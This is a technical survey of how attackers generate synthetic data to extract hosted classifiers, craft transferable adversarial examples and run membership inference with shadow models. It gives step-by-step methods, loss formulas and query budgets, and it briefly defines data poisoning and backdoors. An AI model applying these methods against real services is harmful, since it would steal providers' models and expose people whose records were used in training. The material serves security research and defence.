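# Automated synthesis of training data for attacks on machine learning models

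## Why attacks on machine learning models need data

Automated synthesis of attack data means using programs, often machine learning models themselves, to produce the examples an attacker needs to copy, probe or corrupt someone else's model. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Most such attacks need many examples, and the attacker usually starts with few or none of the right kind.

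A company may keep an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into fixed classes, on its own servers and let customers send it pictures and get back a probability for each class. A customer may want to copy the classifier but have no pictures like those used to build it. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested an attack for this situation in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, using a classifier for CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a program to make artificial images, sent those to the classifier, and trained their own model on the answers. After 20 million queries, the copy reached 0.92 times the original's accuracy. Against a classifier for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the copy reached 0.99 times the original's accuracy after 2 million queries.

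The company built its classifier from a training set, a collection of examples. Each example had a label, the answer the classifier should learn to give, such as "frog" for a picture of a frog. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the labels. A language model generates text piece by piece, so its equivalent of a label may be a whole paragraph. Customers use either kind of model through a query interface, usually an application programming interface (API), which accepts an input and returns an output. The model under attack is the target model, and the attacker's imitation of it is the surrogate model. Synthetic data are examples that a program or model produced, rather than ones a person collected or wrote.

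### The attacks

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to the target model, records the outputs and trains a surrogate on the pairs. The attacker may want the surrogate itself or may use it to practice other attacks. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short threat description, states that if a language model's interface has no rate limits, an attacker can collect thousands of input-output pairs and train a copy for a fraction of the original cost.

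Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Revealing this can be harmful in itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the data suggests that a person has the disease. In one common method, the attacker trains shadow models on known data to learn how a model behaves on examples that were in its training set and on examples that were not.

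Model inversion recovers what the training data looked like. For instance, an attacker might use a face-recognition model to reconstruct a representative face for one person's class. NIST notes that the result resembles the training images, but that the method cannot directly reconstruct them.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or alters examples in a training set that someone else will use. The attacker may want to make the model worse overall, cause an error on one chosen input, or create a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker has chosen.

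An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it but a person notices nothing wrong. The standard methods for crafting one require access to the model's weights. An attacker without that access can train a surrogate model, craft examples against it and send them to the target. Many still work because the two models have similar boundaries between classes. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep learning service, this way, and the classifier misclassified 84.24% of the transferred examples.

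One attack can also make another easier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) collects cases in which extraction enabled inversion, and others in which poisoning made membership inference easier. But in one study it cites, a backdoor made later extraction less effective.

The table lists what each attack needs. The extraction figures come from Truong and colleagues and from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). The figures for membership inference and poisoning follow NIST, and those in the last row follow Papernot and colleagues. The figures are rough guides because the count depends heavily on what the attacker already has.

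| Attack | Inputs needed | Who supplies the labels | Typical number | What makes an example useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Unlabelled inputs of the kind the target handles | The target model | 250 to 4,000 queries with real images from the target's domain; 2 to 20 million with none | It falls in the target's domain and exposes a difference between surrogate and target |
| Membership inference | The record in question, plus similar records for shadow models | The attacker, who knows which records each shadow model saw | One record to test; enough others to train anything from a handful to thousands of shadow models | It resembles the target's training data, so that shadow models behave like the target |
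| Model inversion | A class name and a starting input to adjust | The target model, through its confidence | No set size; the attacker counts queries or adjustment steps per reconstruction | It raises the target's confidence in the class and still looks like real data |
| Data poisoning | Examples that will enter someone else's training set | The attacker, or the victim's own annotators or labelling software | Several for an error on one chosen input; a large share of the set to spoil a model generally | It changes what the model learns and passes inspection |
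| Transferred adversarial examples | Inputs to train a surrogate, then inputs to alter | The target model | About 100 starting images for a ten-digit classifier, doubling with each round of synthesis | It helps to locate the boundary between two classes |

### Building, gathering or generating the data

Building a dataset by hand gives the attacker full control over its content, but it is slow. In practice, attackers do it on a small scale. Papernot and colleagues began with ten images of each digit to attack a classifier of handwritten digits, and used a program to generate the rest.

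Gathering means taking data that already exist. The best-known method, Knockoff Nets, gathers its data. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes how the attacker samples photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, and has the target model label them. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this takes thousands of queries, while methods that train an image generator take millions.

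The weakness of gathered data is distribution shift, meaning that they differ from the data they are meant to imitate. Truong and colleagues measured its effect on attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. When they queried the classifier with CIFAR-100, which comes from the same parent collection of photographs, the surrogate reached 93.5% accuracy. It reached at most 66.6% with house numbers from SVHN and at most 37.2% with handwritten digits from MNIST. They then blended CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel with substitute data, in steps from all CIFAR-10 to all substitute, and accuracy fell as the substitute's share grew. Closely matching data are often unavailable, as *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) points out, because the models most worth copying tend to be those whose owners hold data that nobody else has.

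The remaining option is to generate data, and the simplest way is to use random noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, each of which can take 256 values. Almost none of the 256³⁰⁷² possible images look like anything. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of landing in the region that matters for CIFAR-10 models, and a 0.01% chance for models of MNLI, a language task. Papernot and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, but their surrogates learned nothing usable from it.

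Random noise is sometimes enough, though. Truong and colleagues trained a surrogate to more than 84% accuracy on SVHN using completely random inputs, which they attribute to digit recognition being an easier task. For text, *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) describes an attack on fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT that used random sequences of words as queries, which didn't need to be grammatical or meaningful. On harder image tasks, the attacker has to guide the generation of inputs, typically by using the target's earlier answers to decide what to generate next.

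### Making inputs and making labels

The phrase "synthetic training data" hides two jobs. Somebody has to make the inputs, and somebody has to attach the labels. In extraction the attacker does only the first. If $f$ is the target and $B$ the number of inputs the attacker can send, the surrogate's training set is

$$\{(x_i, f(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{B},$$

where each $x_i$ may be artificial but each $f(x_i)$ is a real output of the target, mistakes included. Poisoning can divide the work the other way. In label flipping, the attacker can take ordinary inputs and give them false labels. In clean-label poisoning the attacker controls the inputs only, and every example carries a label that a human checker would accept. NIST cites malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures do the labelling.

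The main bottleneck in extraction appears to be a lack of inputs rather than a lack of labels. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the labels removed. They used MixMatch, a method that learns from a few labelled examples and guesses labels for the rest. With 250 queries, the surrogate reached 87.98% accuracy, compared with 53.35% for ordinary training on the same 250 answers. Truong and colleagues trained a surrogate without any real images, and it needed 20 million queries to reach about 88%. The two experiments used different training methods, so the 80,000-fold difference in queries is only a rough guide, but it is hard to explain without the lack of inputs.

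Shafran and colleagues argue more generally that the target is mostly a "labeling oracle", and that the attacker's success depends on how much data they have from the target's own distribution. They illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin, which any two queries can recover. If the boundary bends outside the region where the real data lie, the useful part stays the same, but an attacker who cannot tell which region is useful must learn the whole boundary. That takes at least six queries, or ten if it bends more often. The researchers then modified real target models similarly, so that unrelated boundaries applied to inputs from outside the training distribution. They found that access to real in-distribution data mattered more than how the attacker chose queries.

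Two results limit the claim. Attacks with purely synthetic inputs do work against ordinary targets, which have no such decoy boundaries, but they need many queries. The target's labels can also be more useful than human labels. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same kind of model twice on a tenth of ImageNet. It reached 62.5% with the dataset's own labels and 64.5% with the outputs of a target that had learned from a billion Instagram images.

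### What the attacker knows and sees

Security researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights and training data, while a black-box attacker has little beyond the query interface. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for example knowing the architecture but not the weights. Extraction research mostly assumes a black-box attacker. This attacker still has to know what form of input the model accepts, but can generally work out the class names by sending queries and reading the answers, as Jagielski and colleagues observe. The surrogate model does not have to share the target's architecture, as long as it has enough capacity for the task.

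The form of the answer varies more. A hard label gives only the winning class, such as "frog". A confidence vector gives a probability for every class, perhaps 0.70 for frog, 0.25 for cat and the remainder spread over the other eight, which shows that the picture is fairly close to the boundary with cats. Some interfaces return only part of the vector, such as the five highest scores. Papernot and colleagues needed only hard labels, whereas the method of Truong and colleagues depends on the full vector. Shortening the vector does not necessarily make an attack less effective. When Jagielski and colleagues reduced the target's answers from 1,000 class scores to the top five, the surrogates were about as accurate as before.

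The attacker also has a query budget, the number of inputs they can send before price, rate limits or detection stops them. Published assumptions range from 500 queries in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) to no limit in the Knockoff Nets setting. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) counts an attack as successful if, within $q$ queries, the surrogate matches the target on at least a share $t$ of a validation set. Because studies vary the budget, the form of the target's answers and the starting data all at once, *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit model explanations, does not rank extraction methods across papers.

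### Accuracy and agreement

Two scores describe how good a copy is. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the surrogate labels correctly. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which surrogate $\hat f$ and target $f$ give the same answer, right or wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predicted classes match and 0 if they do not.

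Suppose a target model classifies ten test pictures, each of a cat or a dog, and gets only the last two wrong. Its accuracy is 80%. A surrogate that makes the same two mistakes also has 80% accuracy, and its agreement with the target is 100%. A surrogate that misses only the first two pictures also has 80% accuracy, but it matches the target only on pictures three to eight, so its agreement is 60%. A surrogate with no mistakes has 100% accuracy and 80% agreement.

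The relevant score depends on what the attacker wants the copy for. *HODA* (2021) distinguishes stealing, where the attacker wants a model that does the job well, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a model that fails on the same inputs as the target. Using a copy to craft adversarial examples that transfer to the target is reconnaissance. Papernot and colleagues designed their synthetic data to trace the target's boundaries, and *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copies made this way are much less accurate than those from other attacks. A copy can also agree closely with the target and still perform poorly, if the target itself performs poorly.

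Randomness in training also limits how closely an attacker's model can match its target when it learns from examples. The starting weights and the order of the data are both random. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained models on identical data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and varied only these two elements. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of random noise inputs. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement on the ordinary images only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors add small variations of their own.

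## Generating inputs from the target model's answers

Attacks that generate inputs from the target's answers run in a loop. The attacker queries the target to label a first batch of inputs, trains a surrogate on them, uses the surrogate to produce a better batch, and repeats until the query budget runs out. Early methods altered a few real images. Later ones train a neural network to turn random numbers into images, so the attacker needs no real images.

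### Altering a few real images

Papernot and colleagues designed Jacobian-based augmentation for an attacker who has a small set of real inputs and sees only hard labels. The Jacobian of a classifier is a table with a row for each class and a column for each pixel. Each entry gives the rate at which the score for that class changes as the pixel gets brighter. Computing the table requires the model's weights, so the attacker uses the surrogate's Jacobian in place of the target's.

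In round $\rho$, the attacker has the target label every image in the current set $S_\rho$, trains the surrogate $F$ from scratch on the results, and makes one new image from each old one:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F[\tilde O(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $\tilde O(x)$ is the class that the target assigned to $x$, and $J_F[\tilde O(x)]$ is the surrogate's row of slopes for that class. sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the researchers used $\lambda = 0.1$. A pixel at 0.5 therefore moves to 0.6 if brightening it raises the surrogate's score for that class, and to 0.4 if brightening lowers the score. The researchers reasoned that the model's output changes quickly in these directions, so the surrogate needs more labelled examples there.

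The old images stay in the set, so it doubles each round, and $n$ starting images become $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ after $\rho$ rounds. The researchers drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad and ran six rounds, for 6,400 queries to the MetaMind classifier. The surrogate's accuracy on MNIST test images rose from 18.70% to 67.00%, and MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples crafted on it. The higher transfer rate of 84.24% came from a surrogate first trained on 150 real MNIST images, which reached 81.20% accuracy.

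A surrogate can thus misclassify a third of all digits and still be useful for reconnaissance. Less accurate surrogates were also useful against a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes. A surrogate that started from 500 images had 60.12% accuracy, compared with 71.42% for two that started from 1,000, but its adversarial examples transferred to the target about as well as theirs or better.

Doubling the set every round soon requires too many queries, as ten rounds from 100 images would take 102,400. Papernot and colleagues therefore doubled the set only for the first $\sigma$ rounds, then generated new images from $\kappa$ randomly chosen ones per round. The total becomes $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$, which is 3,600 queries for ten rounds with $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$. They also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction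 pushed pixels out of the valid range. After nine rounds, reversing the sign raised agreement with a neural-network target from 78.01% to 89.28%. Adding the random selection lowered it to 82.90%, still above the original method. With both changes and 2,000 queries, they attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified between 91.57% and 97.72% of the transferred examples.

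The method is inherently restricted because every new image is a modified copy of an old one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared it with their own method, SCME, which generates images from scratch. Both had 20,000 queries against an MNIST classifier that returned hard labels. Adversarial examples from the Jacobian method caused an error in 18% to 24% of cases, compared with 63% to 78% for SCME. The low figures partly reflect a stricter test. Liu and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by about 0.13, while Papernot and colleagues had allowed 0.3 and had seen transfer drop to 22.35% at 0.25 in one experiment. But SCME faced the same limit as the Jacobian method in the comparison and still caused far more errors.

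### Training a generator against the target

Truong and colleagues removed the need for starting images by training a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. An untrained generator produces noise. The attacker trains it to produce images on which surrogate and target disagree, and trains the surrogate to remove the disagreement. With $\mathcal G$ for the generator, $\mathcal S$ for the surrogate, $\mathcal V$ for the target and $\mathcal L$ for a measure of disagreement, the whole attack, Data-Free Model Extraction (DFME), is

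$$\min_{\mathcal S}\,\max_{\mathcal G}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[\mathcal L(\mathcal V(\mathcal G(z)),\,\mathcal S(\mathcal G(z)))\big].$$

The design resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The real images in a GAN stay the same throughout training, whereas the most useful images in DFME change whenever the surrogate improves, which later causes problems.

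In each round, the generator first produces 256 images. The attacker queries the target with them, measures the disagreement between the target and the surrogate, and adjusts the generator's weights to increase it. Then, five times, the attacker generates 256 new images, has the target label them, and trains the surrogate to match those labels.

The choice of $\mathcal L$ turned out to matter a great deal. Most earlier work on training one model to imitate another used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

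$$\mathcal L_{KL}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal V_i(x)\log\frac{\mathcal V_i(x)}{\mathcal S_i(x)}$$

Its slope shrinks towards zero as the surrogate approaches the target, so the generator gets less and less guidance. Truong and colleagues instead added up the absolute differences between logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$\mathcal L_{\ell_1}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}|v_i-s_i|$$

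The slope of an absolute-difference loss stays the same however small the difference gets. With this loss, the surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 95.2% on SVHN, compared with 76.7% and 84.7% with the KL divergence.

Most interfaces return probabilities, though, so the attacker has to recover the logits from them. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. The logits of the three targets tested averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the log-probabilities removes the constant. The remaining error was at most about 0.00002, compared with 4 to 5 for uncorrected log-probabilities. Without the correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 73.2%.

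### Estimating a gradient through a black box

Training the surrogate is straightforward, because the attacker has its weights and the target's answers do not depend on them. Training the generator is harder, because the attacker must know how a slight change to an image would affect the disagreement between the surrogate and the target, which depends partly on the target's hidden weights.

Truong and colleagues estimated this gradient with forward differences. The attacker nudges an image $x$ a small distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $\mathbf u_i$, queries the target again and records the change in the loss, $\Delta_i$. Averaging over $m$ directions gives the estimate

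$$\hat g(x)=\frac{d}{m\,\epsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i\,\mathbf u_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. The attacker estimates the gradient for the image, which has 3,072 values in CIFAR-10, and then computes its effect on the generator's weights exactly. Estimating it for the weights directly would mean working with millions of values.

The researchers set $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1$, so they nudged each image only once, in a random direction. If the disagreement rises, the estimate points along the nudge, and if it falls, the estimate points the opposite way. The estimate is crude because a random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average cosine similarity of only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ with the true gradient, ignoring sign. For a CIFAR-10 image this is 0.014, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the estimate is always within 90 degrees of the true gradient. When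 the researchers reversed it at random half of the time, the surrogate never got beyond 20% accuracy.

### Counting the queries

Each image in a generator step costs $m+1$ queries, one for the image and one for each nudged copy. Each image in a surrogate step costs one. With $B$ images per batch, $n_G$ generator steps and $n_S$ surrogate steps, a round uses

$$B\,[\,n_G(m+1)+n_S\,]$$

queries. The settings of Truong and colleagues were $B=256$, $n_G=1$, $n_S=5$ and $m=1$, which gives $256 \times 7 = 1{,}792$ queries per round. Their budget of 20 million for CIFAR-10 therefore paid for about 11,160 rounds, and the 2 million for SVHN paid for about 1,116. Five of every seven queries, or 71%, trained the surrogate directly.

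More directions give a better gradient but leave fewer queries for the surrogate. At $m=10$, a round uses 4,096 queries, and only 31% of them train the surrogate. To reach 85% on CIFAR-10, the attack needed 10.04 million queries with one direction, 10.02 million with three, and 20.00 million with ten.

Additional queries also yield smaller gains. Accuracy was 85% with 10 million queries, 88.1% with 20 million, and 89.9% with 30 million. These totals exclude any queries needed to find good settings, and preliminary experiments suggested that the result can be sensitive to those settings.

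Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi developed a very similar attack, MAZE, at about the same time. It also trains a generator with estimated gradients, but its loss is the KL divergence, and they reported that it could not learn CIFAR-10 when the gradients were estimated from very few directions. Truong and colleagues reimplemented MAZE and got 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 91.1% on SVHN. Their CIFAR-10 figure is well below the one Kariyappa and colleagues reported, and Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code, so the figure isn't a reliable measure of MAZE. Comparing the two losses within DFME gives better evidence, because only the loss changed.

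### When the target returns only a class name

Forward differences depend on tiny changes in the target's probabilities. Suppose the target gives an image a 0.700 probability of being a frog, and gives a nudged copy 0.701. The attacker learns that the nudge moved the image towards "frog". If the interface returns hard labels, the answer is "frog" both times and the attacker learns nothing about the slope. The answer changes only if the nudge crosses a boundary between classes, which a step of 0.001 will rarely do. Hard labels also hide the logits that DFME compares.

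One early solution, ZSDB3KD (2021), searched for the boundary around each synthetic image and used the distances to reconstruct approximate probabilities. *IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) estimates that this takes about 1,000 queries for a single MNIST image. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) puts the total at 4 billion queries.

Later methods train the generator without querying the target. The attacker has the surrogate's weights and can compute its gradients exactly, so the generator is trained against the surrogate, and the target only labels finished images. This removes the generator's term from the query formula, leaving $B\,n_S$ queries per round. However, an untrained surrogate contains no information about the target, so the attacker needs another way to decide which images are useful.

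DFMS-HL, an attack by Sanyal and colleagues, first trains a GAN on images that may be unrelated to the target's task, such as CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10. Computer-drawn pictures of overlapping shapes on a plain background also work. A second network then keeps the generator's output close to these images, while a class-diversity loss spreads the output evenly over the surrogate's classes. The attack uses 100,000 queries for preparation and 8 million in the main phase, about one five-hundredth of ZSDB3KD's total.

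IDEAL starts without any images. The attacker picks a random class for each image and trains the generator until the surrogate assigns the image to that class with high confidence. A second term in the loss balances the classes. The target then labels each image once. Too much training produces images that suit only the current surrogate, so the attacker stops training the generator early and restarts it from random weights each time.

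DisGUIDE (2023) trains two surrogates and uses their disagreement to guide image generation. If they label an image differently, at least one must be wrong about the target, so training on the target's label will help correct it. The attack also stores labelled images and trains on them again, which requires no further queries.

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends DisGUIDE. The attack uses eight generators, so one can make up for classes that another neglects. In each round the generators produce 1,000 images, and the attacker sends only 250 to the target, chosen to cover the classes evenly and cause the most disagreement. The attacker also balances the stored images by class and keeps difficult ones longest. The attacker does not need to know the number of classes in advance and adds each class to the surrogates when it first appears in the target's answers.

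The table gives accuracy with hard labels. The figures for IDEAL, DisGUIDE and CaBaGE come from Rosenthal and colleagues. The target models in the two right-hand columns had 93.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.52% on CIFAR-100.

| Method | What guides the generator | CIFAR-10, 8 million queries | CIFAR-100, 10 million queries | CIFAR-10, 250,000 queries | CIFAR-100, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
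| DFMS-HL | Resemblance to unrelated or computer-drawn pictures, and class balance | Comparable to DFME and MAZE, according to Sanyal and colleagues | – | – | – |
| IDEAL, with every query counted | The surrogate's confidence in a randomly chosen class, and class balance | – | – | 20.40% | 7.94% |
| DisGUIDE | Disagreement between two surrogates, and class balance | 87.93% | 58.72% | 18.05% | 32.65% |
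| CaBaGE | As DisGUIDE, with eight generators and a selection of images | 89.28% | 64.45% | 26.03% | 43.75% |

Zhang and colleagues reported far better results for IDEAL, which beat DFME by 5.83 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with a fiftieth as many queries. But Rosenthal and colleagues found that IDEAL's published code sends several altered versions of each image to the target, while the paper counts them as one query. The true number of queries is twice the stated number for most datasets and 162 times for CIFAR. A stated budget of 250,000 for CIFAR would then be about 40 million queries, twice what Truong and colleagues used.

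Much of the improvement at small budgets seems to come from reusing labelled images. DisGUIDE trains on three stored batches per round and CaBaGE on twelve. When Rosenthal and colleagues raised DisGUIDE's batches to twelve and changed nothing else, its accuracy against one MNIST target rose from 18.11% to 74.10%. The full CaBaGE method reached 86.08% in the same runs. Across 13 targets, CaBaGE was significantly better than this stronger version of DisGUIDE on ten and worse on one.

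### Drifting data and unstable surrogates

Each update to the generator changes the surrogate's training data, so the surrogate may forget what it learned from earlier images. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* attributes large swings in accuracy to this drift. In one DisGUIDE attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the surrogate had 51.43% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. A data-free attacker has no real test images for picking the best version, so the quality of the copy depends on when the query budget runs out.

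Class imbalance makes this worse, as a generator can cause plenty of disagreement with images from only a few classes. The usual correction is to average the surrogates' predicted probabilities over a batch. If $\bar w_c$ is the average for class $c$, the attacker adds a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar w_c\log\bar w_c,$$

which is lowest when all $C$ classes are equally common.

The paper's method, MetaDFME, keeps this penalty and reduces the drift itself by keeping a base generator with weights $\theta_G$. In each round, the attacker copies the base and trains the copy for a few steps to find images on which the current surrogates disagree. The copy, with weights $\hat\theta_G$, generates the round's images. The attacker then moves the base part of the way towards it:

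$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G+\epsilon(\hat\theta_G-\theta_G)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of that move. Over successive rounds, the base should learn the features that useful images share, so that each new copy starts with those features. This approach comes from meta-learning, which trains models to adapt quickly to new tasks.

With 10 million queries and hard labels, MetaDFME reached 85.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.82% for DisGUIDE. On CIFAR-100 it reached 56.42%, compared with 50.21%. The improvement was largest on MNIST, from 79.96% to 90.26%, and smallest on SVHN, from 95.40% to 95.66%. MetaDFME's advantage was also larger early in the attack. In the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 budget, its accuracy averaged 76.37%, compared with 61.20% for DisGUIDE. In the last quarter the averages were 82.95% and 80.94%, so an attacker with a large budget gains less from the method.

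The advantage also depends on the number of training steps for each copy of the generator. MetaDFME used two. With one step it reached 81.00% on CIFAR-10, slightly below DisGUIDE, and with five it reached 83.22%. An attacker without real images could not find out which number works best.

The same experiments raise doubts about some earlier figures. Generators in these attacks produce pixel values from −1 to 1, and the paper points out that the original DisGUIDE experiments scaled the target's data to that range. A real attacker would rarely know the right range. Without the scaling, DisGUIDE reached 81.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 million queries in the new experiments, compared with the 87.93% originally reported with 8 million. DFME reached 59.09% with 30 million queries, compared with the 89.9% that Truong and colleagues had reported. The scaling may not explain the whole difference,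 but published accuracies are probably closer to a best case than to what an attacker should expect.

### Random text

These generators work with images, and their gradient methods do not carry over directly to text because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Rosenthal and colleagues leave data other than images as an open question. Text attackers may have less need of gradient methods, since the estimates of Shafran and colleagues suggest that random inputs are more often useful for language tasks. Krishna and co-authors showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019) that random sequences of words, arranged by simple task-specific rules, were enough to train useful copies of BERT-based models, three years before the similar attack by Khaled and colleagues.

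### Where these methods fail

Data-free attacks do badly with small query budgets. With 250,000 queries, CaBaGE's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33.35%, compared with 10% for guessing. An attack by Jagielski and colleagues that used real but unlabelled images reached 88% with only 250 queries. Data-free attacks need fewer queries on simpler tasks. CaBaGE reached 94.49% against one MNIST classifier with 25,000 queries, and 84.10% against one SVHN classifier with 100,000. When an attack needs a larger budget, a provider that charges for each query or monitors its traffic may stop it before the surrogate is accurate.

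An attacker who wants only adversarial examples can do more with a small number of queries. With 100,000 queries and hard labels, Liu and colleagues caused errors in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10, counting any wrong answer as a success. When they tried to force one particular wrong class, they succeeded in only 14% to 17% of cases.

A large number of classes is another obstacle, especially with hard labels. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CaBaGE's surrogate reached 15.36% accuracy after 2 million queries, compared with 59.28% for the target. More classes mean fewer examples of each, and the surrogate cannot learn a class that the generator never produces. Confidence vectors help a great deal. With them and 10 million queries, CaBaGE's surrogate reached 75.96% on CIFAR-100, close to the target's 77.52%.

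These attacks remain largely untested on high-resolution images. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and Zhang and colleagues shrank their ImageNet pictures from 224 pixels to 64 to speed up training. A full-size picture has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. For attacks that estimate gradients, a single random perturbation would be about seven times less informative, with an average cosine similarity to the true gradient of 0.002. Attacks that take gradients from the surrogate avoid this problem, but their generators still have to learn to produce detailed pictures from class labels alone. An attacker can skip that step by starting with a generator already trained on real pictures.

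## Generating data to find out what a model was trained on

Synthetic data for membership inference should resemble the target model's training set, so that shadow models trained on the synthetic data behave like the target. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models and several ways to generate their training data.

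### Training the shadow models

A model is usually more confident about examples it was trained on than about new ones. The size of the gap varies between models and classes, so the attacker measures it on shadow models, whose training data they know. They train each shadow model on part of a dataset, then query it with those examples and an equal number it was not trained on. They label each resulting confidence vector "in" or "out" and use these vectors to train an attack model, which has one classifier per class, to tell "in" from "out". Finally, they query the target with the record in question and pass the resulting confidence vector to the attack model, which predicts whether the target was trained on that record.

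The main test used shopping records with 600 yes/no features, one for each product a customer might have bought. Google's prediction service trained the target model on 10,000 records to sort customers into 100 purchase styles. Google did not disclose what kind of model the service built, but an attacker could pay the same service to train the shadow models.

### Making data without the training set

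An attacker may know how common each feature is in the population. If 30% of customers buy coffee, the attacker gives each synthetic customer a 30% chance of buying it, and does the same for every other product. This method ignores the fact that some products, such as nappies and baby food, are often bought together. Another attacker may have real but imperfect data. Shokri and colleagues simulated this by altering 10% or 20% of the features in records of places that people had visited.

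An attacker with neither can use the target model's confidence to search for records. They pick a class, start from a random record and change $k$ randomly chosen features at a time. They keep a change if the target's confidence in the class does not fall. After a run of rejections, they halve $k$ to search closer to the best record so far. Once the class is the target's top answer and its confidence exceeds a threshold, they save the record with a probability equal to that confidence, and otherwise keep searching.

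The table shows an invented search for a customer in the class "new parent". The digits stand for nappies, baby food, beer, cat litter, razors and coffee, in that order, and a 1 means the customer bought the item. The search starts with $k=2$, halves $k$ after two rejections in a row and uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Query | Features changed | Record | Confidence in "new parent" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
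| 1 | Random start | 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 0.10 | Starting point |
| 2 | Nappies, cat litter | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0.25 | Accept |
| 3 | Baby food, coffee | 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 0.12 | Reject |
| 4 | Nappies, beer | 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 0.15 | Reject, and reduce $k$ to 1 |
| 5 | Cat litter | 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 0.31 | Accept |
| 6 | Beer | 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 0.62 | Accept, and save with probability 0.62 |

The saved customer still buys razors, which may have nothing to do with being a parent, because the search only has to find a record that the target classifies with enough confidence. On the real shopping data, Shokri and colleagues started with $k=128$, never let $k$ fall below 4, and set the confidence threshold at 0.2. Each record took 156 queries on average, so their 30,000 records required about 4.7 million queries. The other two methods generate data without querying the target.

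### Results with real and synthetic data

Shokri and colleagues reported precision, the share of records the attack labelled "in" that were in the training set, and recall, the share of training records that the attack found. They tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would give 50% precision. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two and are approximate.

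| Data for the shadow models | Precision | Recall | Non-members wrongly labelled "in" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: real records | 93.5% | 99.4% | 7% | 96% |
| Shopping: search on the target's confidence | 89.6% | 52.6% | 6% | 73% |
| Shopping: known feature frequencies | 79.5% | 99.1% | 26% | 87% |
| Locations: real records | 67.8% | 98% | 47% | 76% |
| Locations: 10% of features altered | 66.6% | 99% | 50% | 75% |
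| Locations: 20% of features altered | 61.3% | 100% | 63% | 68% |

The attack trained on data from the search had nearly the same precision as the one trained on real data but missed almost half of the members. It did worst on rare classes, with precision below 10% for a few that each made up less than 0.6% of the target's training set, some with fewer than 30 records. The target was trained on too few examples of these classes to classify them confidently, so the search had little to guide it. The attack trained on data generated from feature frequencies identified nearly every member but raised many more false alarms. Small errors in real data had little effect on the attack's accuracy.

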